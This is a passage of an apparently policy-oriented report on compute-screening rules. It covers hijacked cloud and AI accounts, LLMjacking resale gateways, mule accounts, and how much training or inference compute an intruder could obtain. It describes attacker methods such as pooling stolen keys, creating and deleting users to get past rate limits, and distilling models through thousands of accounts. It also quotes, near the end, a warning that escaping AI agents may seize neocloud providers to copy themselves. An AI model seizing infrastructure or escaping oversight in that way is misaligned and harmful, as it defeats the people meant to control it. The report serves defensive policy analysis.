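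Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first investigation. Some of these servers are decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or already compromised. However, Lumelsky and Elbaz report that many of the exposed servers belong to active startups, research laboratories and AI projects on cloud platforms.

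When such a cluster runs on rented machines, the customer file is as uninformative as it is after a credential theft, and the provider's other records may be even less useful. The provider's log may contain no suspicious login or unexpected launch, because the customer started the machines and the attacker sends jobs straight to Ray, which the customer runs. If the customer pays by the hour for machines that were already running, the bill may not change either.

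| Case | What the provider's activity log would probably show | What the bill would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's case, November 2025 | Requests from the customer's own users and roles, one of them newly created | About $2.73 for the GPU machine, plus the model use |
| AWS mining campaign | A customer's user, on an unfamiliar network, launching many machines | A sharp rise |
| Intrusion through a GitHub token, April 2026 | New GPU machines and quota requests in the customer's name | A rise |
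| Exposed Ray clusters | Possibly nothing new | Possibly no change |

The false reading of 0 percent also shows a risk in plans to calculate compute from usage records. The formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* multiplies a chip's peak speed by its utilisation. If a provider took the utilisation figure from the customer's own monitoring software, it could report almost no computation for GPUs that had been busy for weeks.

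### How strong the evidence is for each use

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented use of hijacked machines. AWS and Oligo each observed it directly, AWS in several customers' accounts and Oligo on Ray clusters. Mining also appeals to attackers because it needs no data, can start at once and lets them keep whatever they have earned if the owner shuts the machines down an hour later.

Investigators also find mining easier to recognise than other work. Miners usually connect to known addresses to collect tasks and report results, and they tend to run well-known programs. AWS lists alerts for both. An AI training job may use the same software as the customer's legitimate jobs and doesn't need to contact any suspicious address. The large number of mining cases therefore partly reflects how easy mining is to identify, and the proportions in published reports are not a reliable measure of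 how hijacked accounts are used.

There is also good evidence that intruders use stolen access for AI inference, the running of a finished model. Most of it concerns hosted models, which the provider already runs, so the thief never controls a GPU. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped the theft. The evidence that intruders run models they choose themselves on a victim's machines is thinner, and rests mainly on Google's report of suspected activity by UNC6508. The April 2026 intruder had started GPU machines and installed software for AI agents, which comes close to that.

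The public evidence on training consists of the faulty script that Sysdig reported and a machine that ran for five minutes. None of these cases involved a completed training run, even a small one. Such attempts are likely to be fewer because training needs data and working code, and a large run also needs many machines with fast connections between them for days or weeks. The intruder in the Sysdig case could not get even one machine of the preferred type and lost the account within two hours.

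Losing an account doesn't necessarily end a training run, because training programs regularly save their progress and an intruder who copied the saved files elsewhere could continue on another machine. Sysdig's script included steps for saving and loading such files. An intruder with a supply of accounts could in principle train a small model in stages, though this would be slow and require a new setup each time.

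### What these reports would miss

A case becomes public only if someone notices the intrusion, works out what the intruder did and decides to publish. Some kinds of misuse are much less likely than others to get through all three steps.

The most obvious omission is intruders who use little compute. The miners in the AWS campaign started as many machines as they could. Someone who used two GPUs for a few hours each night, in an account that normally runs 200, would be much harder to notice. UNC6508 stole data from US and Canadian research institutions for more than a year before anyone detected it, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. It wasn't stealing compute, but a group that can stay hidden for that long could probably also run modest AI jobs unnoticed.

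Even after an intrusion is discovered, investigators may not be able to tell what the machines did, because activity logs do not record the programs on a server. Once the intruder deletes the server, its memory is lost, and often its disks too. Brucato and Clark had the complete sequence of requests and still had to infer the purpose from a script left in storage. The victim had also not turned on the recording of model requests, which the intruder checked before using the models, so the log showed which models the intruder called but not the prompts. If a similar intruder had trained a small model and removed the files, investigators might well have recorded the case only as unauthorised GPU use.

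The publishers also see only part of the market. AWS and Google have large security teams and report mainly on their own customers and investigations. Smaller companies that rent out GPUs may have nobody looking for such cases, and may not want to publicise the ones they find. Sysdig, Oligo and AWS all sell products that detect the attacks they describe, so they have reason to publish striking incidents but little reason to estimate how rare they are. None of the three reports the share of rented GPU time that goes to people other than the account holder, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

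These gaps are a bigger problem for small jobs than for very large ones. At the price in Sysdig's case, 100 of the eight-GPU machines would add about $2.4 million a month to a customer's bill, and most customers would notice by the time the bill arrived. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has used a hijacked account for a very large training run at an unwitting customer's expense, but weak evidence about jobs that cost a few hundred dollars.

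These cases are also weak evidence about mule accounts, because almost all of them were found when a customer or a security company was looking for an intruder, and a mule has no reason to look for one.

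## The trade in hijacked and sold accounts

Someone who steals access to a cloud account can sell it instead of using it, and many buyers now want it for AI. LLMjacking is security researchers' term for using stolen credentials to run hosted language models at the account holder's expense. After a resale, the person using the account is neither the verified account holder nor the thief, and may never have dealt with either. Some account holders also sell access to their own accounts.

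### How resale works

Different people often run different stages of a resale business. Some collect credentials from leaks, malware and break-ins, and others test which ones still work. A reseller then loads the working credentials into a gateway, a server that forwards each paying customer's requests to a model provider, using one of the stolen credentials for each request. The customer receives a key to the gateway and never sees the stolen credentials.

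In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant described this trade and called its gateways "LLM Mixers". TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* explains that the resellers pool stolen credentials, meter each customer's use and hide where the requests come from. In one investigation, Google saw two groups working together to break into companies' AI services and make money from them.

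Suppose the stranger who copied the university lab's key had sold it to a reseller, and the key also gave access to hosted models. One of the reseller's customers starts a long programming task. The reseller's gateway might send the first request through the lab's account, the second through a retailer's and the third through a dental clinic's. The provider would have records of three verified customers, each making one ordinary request. If the university found out about the theft and revoked the key, the reseller's customer might not notice, because the gateway would switch to another account. Investigators who caught the thief might be able to identify the reseller, but not the people who had used the key.

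Only the reseller's records connect a buyer to a request, and those records may not contain a name. *Free tokens for sale* (2026), a study by the login software company Okta, reports that resellers take cryptocurrency and that many ask for no personal information. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) says that attacks made through stolen AI access are far harder for investigators to trace to their source.

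The security company Pillar Security used decoy AI servers to observe how attackers find and resell access to AI models. According to Techzine, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. One group of machines searched the internet for exposed AI services, and a second tested whether those services responded. A marketplace linked to the testing then sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 percent below the usual price. The attackers were looking for services that required no login, so the study is better evidence of how resale is organised than of how many stolen cloud credentials resellers hold. By the end of January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a campaign separate from the resale business, which seemed to be looking for ways into companies' internal systems.

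### The first cases, in 2024 and 2025

Sysdig, which later reconstructed the intrusion of November 2025, named the practice in *LLMjacking* (2024). Its researchers had seen intruders use stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models. The intruders also had gateway software that could serve many people from a set of stolen credentials, a sign that they meant to sell access. Sysdig estimated from the model's price and the account's limits that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

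Later that year, in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), Sysdig raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for newer and more expensive models. It also reported that some of the demand came from people in sanctioned countries, who could not get the models lawfully, and some from users whom a provider had banned. Identity-based screening is supposed to exclude these people, but a stolen account gives them both free use of a model and an identity that the provider will accept.

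In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of ten unnamed resellers in a US federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Two months later it named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it at various prices; and users, who made forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Because the requests for these images used paying customers' keys, Microsoft could identify the companies that had lost the keys from its customer records, but not the people making the images.

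### The Google and Mandiant findings of November 2026

By 2026, actual losses had reached Sysdig's estimates. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges in individual incidents passed $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports victims among financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. In several incidents, the victim had never switched on the AI services the intruder used. A company can therefore appear in a provider's records as a heavy user of AI without having run a model itself.

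The best-known figures come from one case. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes an actor who made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Google linked the actor to a service that sold unlimited use for around $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google believes the service relies on stolen keys to make a profit.

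The calls averaged about 17 a second. A few hundred customers using automated programming tools could easily produce that much traffic, though one person typing could not. The $1 million may have built up over more than those eight hours, since Google's headline figure for a single day is only "exceeding $100,000". The reseller would have had to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as the victim lost, but it could profit from far fewer because the victim was paying for the models.

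TechRadar describes other methods from the same report. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used stolen keys to try to create more keys and turn on related services, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another intruder signed victims up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose expensive models. It kept creating and deleting software users to get around rate limits, and checked the billing page to see how much the victim owed. A third offered models from several companies under its own brand name, so buyers might not have known whose model they were using.

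Google chose to publish these cases. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, points out that Google does not give the number of incidents or victims or the total loss, so the figures are not averages. They show that one hijacked account can be used very heavily before anyone stops it, but not how often this happens. Google expects criminals to put more effort into LLMjacking than into cryptocurrency mining from now on.

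### Why victims can take weeks to notice

The victims include METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026, a thief stole one of its API keys for publicly available models. According to METR (2026), the thief used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or almost $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits, so the figure is their commercial value, not money METR lost (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

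METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff often ran very large experiments and were used to odd error messages about usage limits. Its dashboard did not show all users the requests that exceeded those limits. And because the credits were free, no bill drew attention to the use, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on the key. METR did not report whether the thief resold the access. Theft is harder to notice when the customer legitimately uses a lot of AI, and a compute regulator would be most interested in such customers.

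People with smaller accounts may notice a hijacking only when the bill comes. Kirk mentions a software architect who opened a bill in April 2026 and found $25,000 of use he had not authorised.

In September 2026, the security company Fortinet described a case in which an intruder used a leaked AWS administrator's key to subscribe the victim's account to AI models and run up charges (Ahmed, 2026, *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*). The purchases would have looked to the provider like deliberate orders from the customer.

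### Where the accounts come from and what access costs

Kirk divides the supply into accounts that criminals take over and accounts they open under false identities. For the first kind, Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a collection of infostealer data posted on a messaging service on August 2, 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It included 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of which had not expired, and 24 working keys for other AI services. Okta did not log in with the session tokens, and their owners or Anthropic may already have cancelled some. Sellers release such collections for free to attract subscribers, so the paid supply is probably larger.

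The sellers behave much like ordinary businesses. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that they offer 24-hour customer support, refunds and bulk discounts.

Accounts opened under false identities are mainly a way to collect free credit. One reseller in Okta's study told customers that it pooled accounts holding a $100 sign-up credit from AWS and charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price for each request. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. Another reseller, which also had fewer than 1,000 users, said it used credits meant for startups. Okta also counted more than 105,000 automated attempts, all from 251 network addresses, to open accounts at an AI video company with a free trial. Stricter checks at sign-up could reduce the supply of falsely opened accounts, but might make hijacked accounts more valuable to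 resellers.

Much of the demand comes from China, where the leading US companies do not offer their models. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (May 2026), Qian found developers, professors, students and hobbyists buying access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the official price. Most want help with ordinary work. Kirk adds that the resellers' websites look professional enough that some buyers may not realise they are breaking the provider's terms.

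| Offer | Advertised price | Apparent source of the access |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited model use, in Google's report | About $60 a month | Stolen keys, in Google's view |
| More than 30 model providers, in Techzine | 40 to 60 percent below the usual price | Exposed AI services |
| Individual requests, in Okta's study | 5 to 15 percent of the official price | Sign-up credits |
| Anthropic's models in China, in Qian | As little as 10 percent of the official price | A mixture, including free credits, shared subscriptions and stolen payment cards |

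Some resellers can charge low prices because they cheat their customers, so a low price does not prove that the access is stolen. Qian cites a German study of 17 resellers that found many of them substituting cheaper models. Access sold as one of Google's Gemini models scored 37 percent on a medical test on which the real model scored almost 84 percent. Chinese developers also told Qian that resellers make much of their money by keeping customers' conversations and selling them as training data, though Qian could not confirm how common this is.

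### One operator behind many accounts

Pooling accounts can also hide how much one operator is using. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from Anthropic's models to train their own. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could produce in ordinary use. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

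Anthropic describes these accounts as fraudulent, which suggests that most were opened for this purpose rather than hijacked. But a gateway can use a hijacked account, or one opened by a mule, in the same way. If a regulator limited use per verified customer, 24,000 accounts could each stay far below the limit while three companies received all the answers.

Anthropic did find the campaigns, so a provider that compares accounts can sometimes recognise a common operator. Qian doubts this will work as well against someone trying to avoid detection. A person with a harmful project could split it into innocent-looking requests and send them through different accounts. The provider would see the reseller's network address instead of the person's, and if it banned an account, the reseller could replace it within hours.

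This evidence does not easily apply to rented GPUs. A gateway can spread a customer's work over many accounts because each request to a hosted model is short and separate. A GPU instance belongs to one account for as long as it runs, and the machines in a large training run must constantly exchange data, which is difficult to arrange across the accounts of unrelated companies. Muncaster quotes Google as listing "GPU hardware provisioning" among the ways criminals profit from stolen access, and the price file in Sysdig's 2025 case may have been meant for a buyer. But the largest loss in Google's report came from model calls, and the prices were also for model calls. Criminals probably do resell stolen GPU machines, but there is little public evidence of how much.

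### Why a willing holder can pass login checks

Stronger login checks stop thieves by requiring something only the account holder has, such as their phone or face. But the holder of a mule account has knowingly sold or lent it, and can pass these checks for the buyer.

Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys at sign-up. A passkey is a login credential that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine website, so a phishing page cannot capture it. Okta argues that nobody can farm or share passkeys in bulk, and it had not seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it was tracking. This is a good argument for using passkeys against software that opens thousands of accounts, but Okta concedes that they will not stop a determined person from opening one. A mule can log in with a passkey and then give the buyer access by creating an access key or adding a user, both of which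 account holders do every day.

A mule can work for a buyer without handing over any credentials. The buyer could send a program and some data, and the mule could run the job and send back the results. The mule would correctly pass every identity check, because the verified person would be at the keyboard, using their own device, and a fresh selfie would match the identity document. To find out whose work it was, the provider would have to learn something about the job or about the mule's dealings with the buyer.

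### Who would pay for a mule account

A hijacked account gives the intruder free computing until someone stops it. A mule account usually isn't free, because the provider bills the mule, who will want the buyer to pay in advance. The buyer mainly gets a name the provider will accept. Mule accounts should therefore appeal most to customers who can pay but would fail the provider's checks, such as companies under export restrictions.

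But in some cases the buyer also saves money, such as when the account holds free credit or the mule never intends to pay the bill. Subscriptions with a fixed monthly price also leave room for a profit. Qian describes resellers who sell other people's unused allowances or divide one $200 monthly plan among several users. An account holder who sells an unused allowance is a small-scale mule, though many might consider it no worse than sharing a television subscription.

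A mule account may last longer than a stolen one, because the mule has no reason to complain. A seller in Okta's study offered an account at the AI video company for $40 and claimed that it was less likely to be shut down than a hacked one. The seller had made the account for sale, so it was not strictly a mule's. The offer also turned out to be a scam, so the $40 is poor evidence of a market price. Buying from a mule has its own risk, since the mule can change the password and keep the money.

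### Evidence that people sell verified accounts

The closest evidence concerns accounts with AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic began to ask some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian reports that some of the people who supply accounts to resellers have responded by using AI to forge documents and faces, while others send agents to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit real people to complete the checks in person. A better document check might catch the forgeries, but it would approve the recruits because they use their own identities.

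Qian bases the description of the recruiting on informal conversations and desk research, and gives no number of recruits or accounts. There is a precedent, however, in Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different person. It led to a black market in which scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. People who sell their identity for so little may not understand what they are agreeing to. Qian warns that others can reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the recruits may be held responsible for what the buyers do.

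The evidence for cloud computing is much thinner. Google, Okta and Qian write mainly about access to hosted models, and none counts verified cloud accounts that holders sold to someone who wanted GPUs. The KYC proposals for AI compute mostly concern companies, while the recruits in Qian's account are individuals. A company acting as a mule could present the buyer's work as its own research or as a contract for a client. It would look much like a lawful reseller, except that it would hide the arrangement from the provider.

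The lack of documented cases may mean that few people sell such accounts, perhaps because restricted companies have easier ways to get computing power. It may also mean that such sales go undiscovered, since there is no victim to report them.

### What banks' experience with money mules shows

Banks have dealt for decades with a similar problem, money mules, who let criminals move stolen money through bank accounts in the mules' names. The FBI distinguishes mules who do not know they are part of a crime, those who ignore warning signs, and those who take part knowingly. Recruiters often approach students and job seekers, sometimes with a fake job offer. A recruiter for cloud accounts could do much the same, for example by advertising for people to "test" a provider's service. Someone who fell for this would have passed the identity check honestly and might answer the provider's questions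 honestly too.

Identity checks have not stopped money mules. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that an international operation in 2023 had identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and had led to 1,013 arrests. European banks must verify their customers by law, so most of these mules had presumably passed a check when they opened their accounts. The checks still helped the police by leading them to a real person they could question about the recruiter, whereas the same records for a hijacked account lead only to the victim.

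Banks therefore also watch what happens in an account after it opens. A typical warning sign is a student's account that receives large payments from strangers and sends the money on within hours. A cloud provider could look for similar changes, such as a small web-design company that suddenly rents dozens of GPUs. But many honest companies start using AI just as suddenly, and the provider usually cannot see what the machines are doing.

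Banks also get help that a cloud provider would lack. Theft victims usually report their losses, and investigators can follow the payment to the mule's account and then to the next bank. A buyer of computing power takes away a file, such as a trained model, which can leave the provider's network without passing through another company that has to keep records. There may also be no victim to ask for an investigation.

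UK banks also share information about mules. A bank can report a suspected mule to Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, which can keep the record for six years. The record can make it difficult for that person to open an account elsewhere. No comparable register for cloud customers is publicly known, so a mule expelled by one provider could try another.

British banks have a financial reason to look for mules, too. Since October 2024, when someone is tricked into sending money to a fraudster, the bank that received the payment has generally had to cover half the refund. A bank with many mules among its customers therefore loses money. A cloud provider has a financial reason not to look, since a mule who pays on time brings in revenue.

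## How much AI compute a hijacked account can supply

Most proposals to screen compute customers are about very large amounts of computing. How far hijacked accounts undermine them depends on how much computing an intruder can get before someone ends the access. A short formula gives the answer in FLOP, the unit that regulators use:

Compute obtained = accounts × chips per account × peak speed × utilisation × seconds before shutdown

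It is the usage formula from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* with the number of accounts added.

### What one machine can do

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations (FLOP) it could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. The machine that ran for five minutes in Sysdig's case used A100 chips, for which NVIDIA lists a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. NVIDIA's higher figure of 624 trillion applies only to models in which half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, which ordinary training doesn't produce. At 40 percent utilisation, a machine with eight A100s performs 8 × 312 trillion × 0.4, or about 10^15 FLOP per second.

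The H100, the A100's successor, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second in the same format. Eight of them running at 40 percent of that peak perform about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second.

| Running time | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP |

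Forty percent utilization is reasonable for a well-tuned training run. An intruder's hastily written program might reach half that, which would halve every figure in the table. A skilled operator could do somewhat better by using 8-bit numbers, which H100s can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

### Comparison with regulatory thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992, and a machine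 with eight A100s has a TPP of 39,936.

The same calculation gives about 15,800 TPP for an H100. That agrees with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The November rule applies to data centers that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China and certain other countries.

| Threshold | Machines with eight A100s | Machines with eight H100s |
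|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP within 30 days | 39 | 13 |
| 10^25 FLOP within 30 days | About 3,900 | About 1,200 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | About 300 | About 95 |

The last row has no time limit because TPP measures how much hardware someone can use at once. Three hundred A100 machines running for five minutes would do about as much work as one machine running for a day. Over 30 days, the 300 machines would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and they would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25. The TPP threshold is still low enough to matter for more than training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule concerns computing power that can be used to train or run advanced models.

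Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the chips across linked data centers, so a restricted company can't stay below 12,000,000 TPP by spreading its work over connected sites. But chips it used through hijacked accounts would not count towards that total, for the same reason as in the university lab example.

### Quotas and scarce chips

Quotas limit how many chips an account can rent. AWS sets them separately for each region, and a launch that would exceed the quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. The European edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives a default quota of zero for the family of machines that includes A100s and H100s. An intruder with a key to an ordinary account therefore can't rent these chips unless AWS has raised the account's quota, which it does on request and automatically as a customer's use grows. The account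 in Sysdig's case could start an eight-A100 machine, so AWS had presumably raised its quota before the intruder arrived.

New Google Cloud accounts also have an overall limit on GPUs. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on a Google developer forum, a customer complains that this limit was zero and that Google refused to raise it, although the project needed only one small GPU. An intruder in a small, new account might be refused too, though one complaint doesn't establish how Google usually treats such requests.

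AWS quotas are a crude limit on AI compute because they count virtual processors, the units of ordinary computing power that come with each machine. An eight-A100 machine uses 96 of these and a single-H100 machine uses 16, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. A quota of 96 therefore allows either one eight-A100 machine or six single-H100 machines, and the six H100s together have 2.4 times the peak speed of the eight A100s. AWS has offered the single-H100 machine since August 2025, according to its *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025). The quota also doesn't limit how long a machine runs.

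An intruder with enough quota may still find no machines available, as happened in Sysdig's case. Google warns in its documentation that quotas do not guarantee availability. For Nvidia's H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 chips, Google offers no standard quota, only quotas for machines that the customer has committed to pay for or that Google can take back at short notice.

How much protection this gives depends on the market. In September 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out GPUs, reported that supply had "gone to zero". By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. An intruder who fails to get a machine one month may succeed the next, even if the provider's security hasn't changed.

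### Bills and running time

The running time depends largely on when somebody notices the intrusion, often from the bill. At Brucato and Clark's price of $32.77 an hour, the 3,900 machines needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $92 million over 30 days. H100s cost less per FLOP. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 per GPU-hour for mid-October. At $2.74 to $3.53 per GPU-hour, 10^25 FLOP would cost between $19 million and $25 million, and 10^23 FLOP between $190,000 and $250,000.

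Few customers could overlook an extra $19 million, but some might overlook an extra $200,000, because victims have already overlooked more. The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 worth of model calls in three weeks before anyone noticed. At the October transaction price, $600,000 would rent H100s for about 219,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. But METR's key gave access to hosted models and could not have started GPU machines, and few organisations have such large allowances.

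### Joining many accounts together

An intruder who can't get enough chips from one account could use several, but few stolen accounts come with much GPU quota. Among the AWS keys that Truffle Security retested and whose spending it could read, only 50 accounts had spent more than $1,000 in a month. If all 50 had quota for an eight-A100 machine, the machines were available, and nobody shut any of them down for 30 days, together they would supply about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over one percent of 10^25. Criminals may hold better accounts than researchers can find in public, but they would need a great many to reach 10^25.

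The machines' computing power also doesn't simply add up when they train one large model. Usually, each machine works on a different part of the data, and after every step they all combine their changes to the model. For a model with 12 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one set of changes takes up 24 gigabytes. The eight-A100 machine's 400-gigabit network connection can send that in about half a second. A 10-gigabit internet connection would take 19 seconds at every step, and the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting.

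Newer methods reduce this problem by having the machines combine their changes far less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents. Those machines belonged to willing participants, whereas an intruder would keep losing machines as their owners discovered the intrusion.

### Fine-tuning and running models

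Many uses of AI need far less compute than training a large model from scratch. One is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further on new examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the data.

The script in Sysdig's case was meant for a model with 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning such a model on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 12 billion × 100 million, or 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP. An eight-A100 machine could do that in two hours for about $66. Training the same model from scratch on 240 billion tokens, a conventional amount for its size, would take the machine 200 days and cost nearly $160,000. The owner of a hijacked account could easily miss a $66 charge but would be very unlikely to miss one of nearly $160,000.

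Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. The chips usually reach lower utilisation than in training because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. At 10 percent utilisation, an eight-A100 machine answering many requests at once could produce about 150 million tokens a day from a model with 70 billion parameters, which is more text than a thousand novels contain. The model would fit in the machine's memory, and if it were an open-weight model, its developer would already have paid for the training. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of AI that concern it, and an intruder could pursue either by running an existing model.

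These jobs are also easy to divide, because copies of a model can answer questions in separate accounts without exchanging data. If the intruder used one H100 in each of a hundred accounts for one day, they would get a total of about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than an eight-A100 machine supplies in a month. Each owner's bill would rise by $66 to $85 at the October prices, though large providers often charge more. The intruder would still need a hundred accounts with GPU quota.

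### Accounts of large AI customers

An intruder who hijacks a large AI customer's account avoids most of these limits at once. The account has high quotas and very large bills, so a few more GPUs running overnight would look normal. If the company rents 10,000 H100s, an intruder who used 200 of them for 30 days would get about 2 × 10^23 FLOP from only 2 percent of its GPUs. Since the GPUs are in the same cluster, they would also have the fast connections that training requires.

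The bill might not change much either, because large customers often reserve machines in advance and pay for them whether or not they use them. An intruder who ran jobs on idle reserved machines would not need more quota or have to compete for free capacity. To detect the intruder, the company would have to notice the jobs themselves or find that its own staff were waiting longer for GPUs.

To steal 10^25 FLOP of compute, the intruder would need about 9,750 H100s for 30 days. That is almost everything this company rents, and its engineers would notice within hours that their own work had stopped. A theft of that size would be practical only from one of the very largest AI developers, or over a much longer period. With 200 GPUs, it would take about four years.

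An intruder could also break into the provider itself. Many neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, are young, and *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* reports "security horror stories" from SemiAnalysis' testing of them. Nanos and colleagues quote a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the next AI agents to escape human control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. An intruder with control of a provider's systems might be able to use machines belonging to many customers, or create accounts without any identity check. Quotas would offer little protection, since the provider's own systems enforce them. Breaking into a provider is the most plausible way for an intruder to get thousands of connected GPUs, though no public case is known to have supplied large amounts of AI compute.

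### Two conclusions about the gap

It is reasonable to conclude that compromised accounts matter little for frontier training, the training of the most capable models. The machine in Sysdig's case could have performed at most about 3 × 10^17 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. That is around 30 million times less than 10^25 FLOP, and training the largest models of 2026 takes considerably more than 10^25. This conclusion matters for overall risk only if the worst dangers come from models that are very expensive to train. It also assumes that the intruder controls neither a provider nor one of the largest customers, and that the account holder wants the intruder gone.

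The last assumption fails for mule accounts. A company that secretly rents GPUs for someone else can request higher quotas in its own name, sign a contract for thousands of connected machines and pay the bill with the buyer's money. At the October prices, a buyer with $25 million could get 10^25 FLOP this way. At frontier scale, willing account holders are therefore a more serious problem for identity-based screening than stolen keys.

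One hijacked machine is enough to fine-tune a model or run it for a day, so others will conclude that the gap is serious. That conclusion assumes that people can do serious harm with models of that size, and that hijacking gives an operator something otherwise hard to get. The second assumption is often wrong, because a day on eight H100s costs about $530 at the October transaction price, and Egan and Heim's scheme would not require a check for it, since its threshold is near the compute used for the largest models. Someone who can pay that much gains little from theft except a free machine and another person's name on the records. The name matters more to someone who is under sanctions or expects a police investigation.

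Hijacked accounts would become a bigger problem for KYC if governments extended the checks to smaller jobs. Lowering a threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP would bring many more dangerous uses under the rules, but an intruder trying to avoid the check would need 13 eight-H100 machines for a month instead of about 1,200.

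## What compute screening rules and proposals say about unauthorised users

Rules and proposals for compute screening cover customers who lie about who they are in detail, but contain very little about honest customers who lose control of their accounts. Some of the proposed or required measures would still expose a hijacker, but mostly as a side effect of checks meant to detect something else.

### Researchers' proposals

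Egan and Heim modelled their 2023 scheme on banking, and their section on evasion covers two methods. One is "structuring", in which a customer splits a large project into pieces that each stay below the reporting threshold, as people split bank deposits to keep them under $10,000. The other is using a shell company to hide the real owner. In both cases the evader is a customer, so the remedies also concern customers. Providers would share information to spot a company buying from several of them, and would identify each company's beneficial owners. Neither step would detect an unauthorised user of a genuine university's account.

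The scheme's continuing checks are more useful. Providers would watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, purchases beyond the expected size of the project, connections from network addresses in a country of concern, and large data transfers to or from such a country. Egan and Heim treat the addresses and transfers as evidence that the customer has ties to the country, but these signs could equally mean that someone there has stolen the customer's key. A provider that followed the list mechanically might report the victim of the theft to the government as a high-risk customer.

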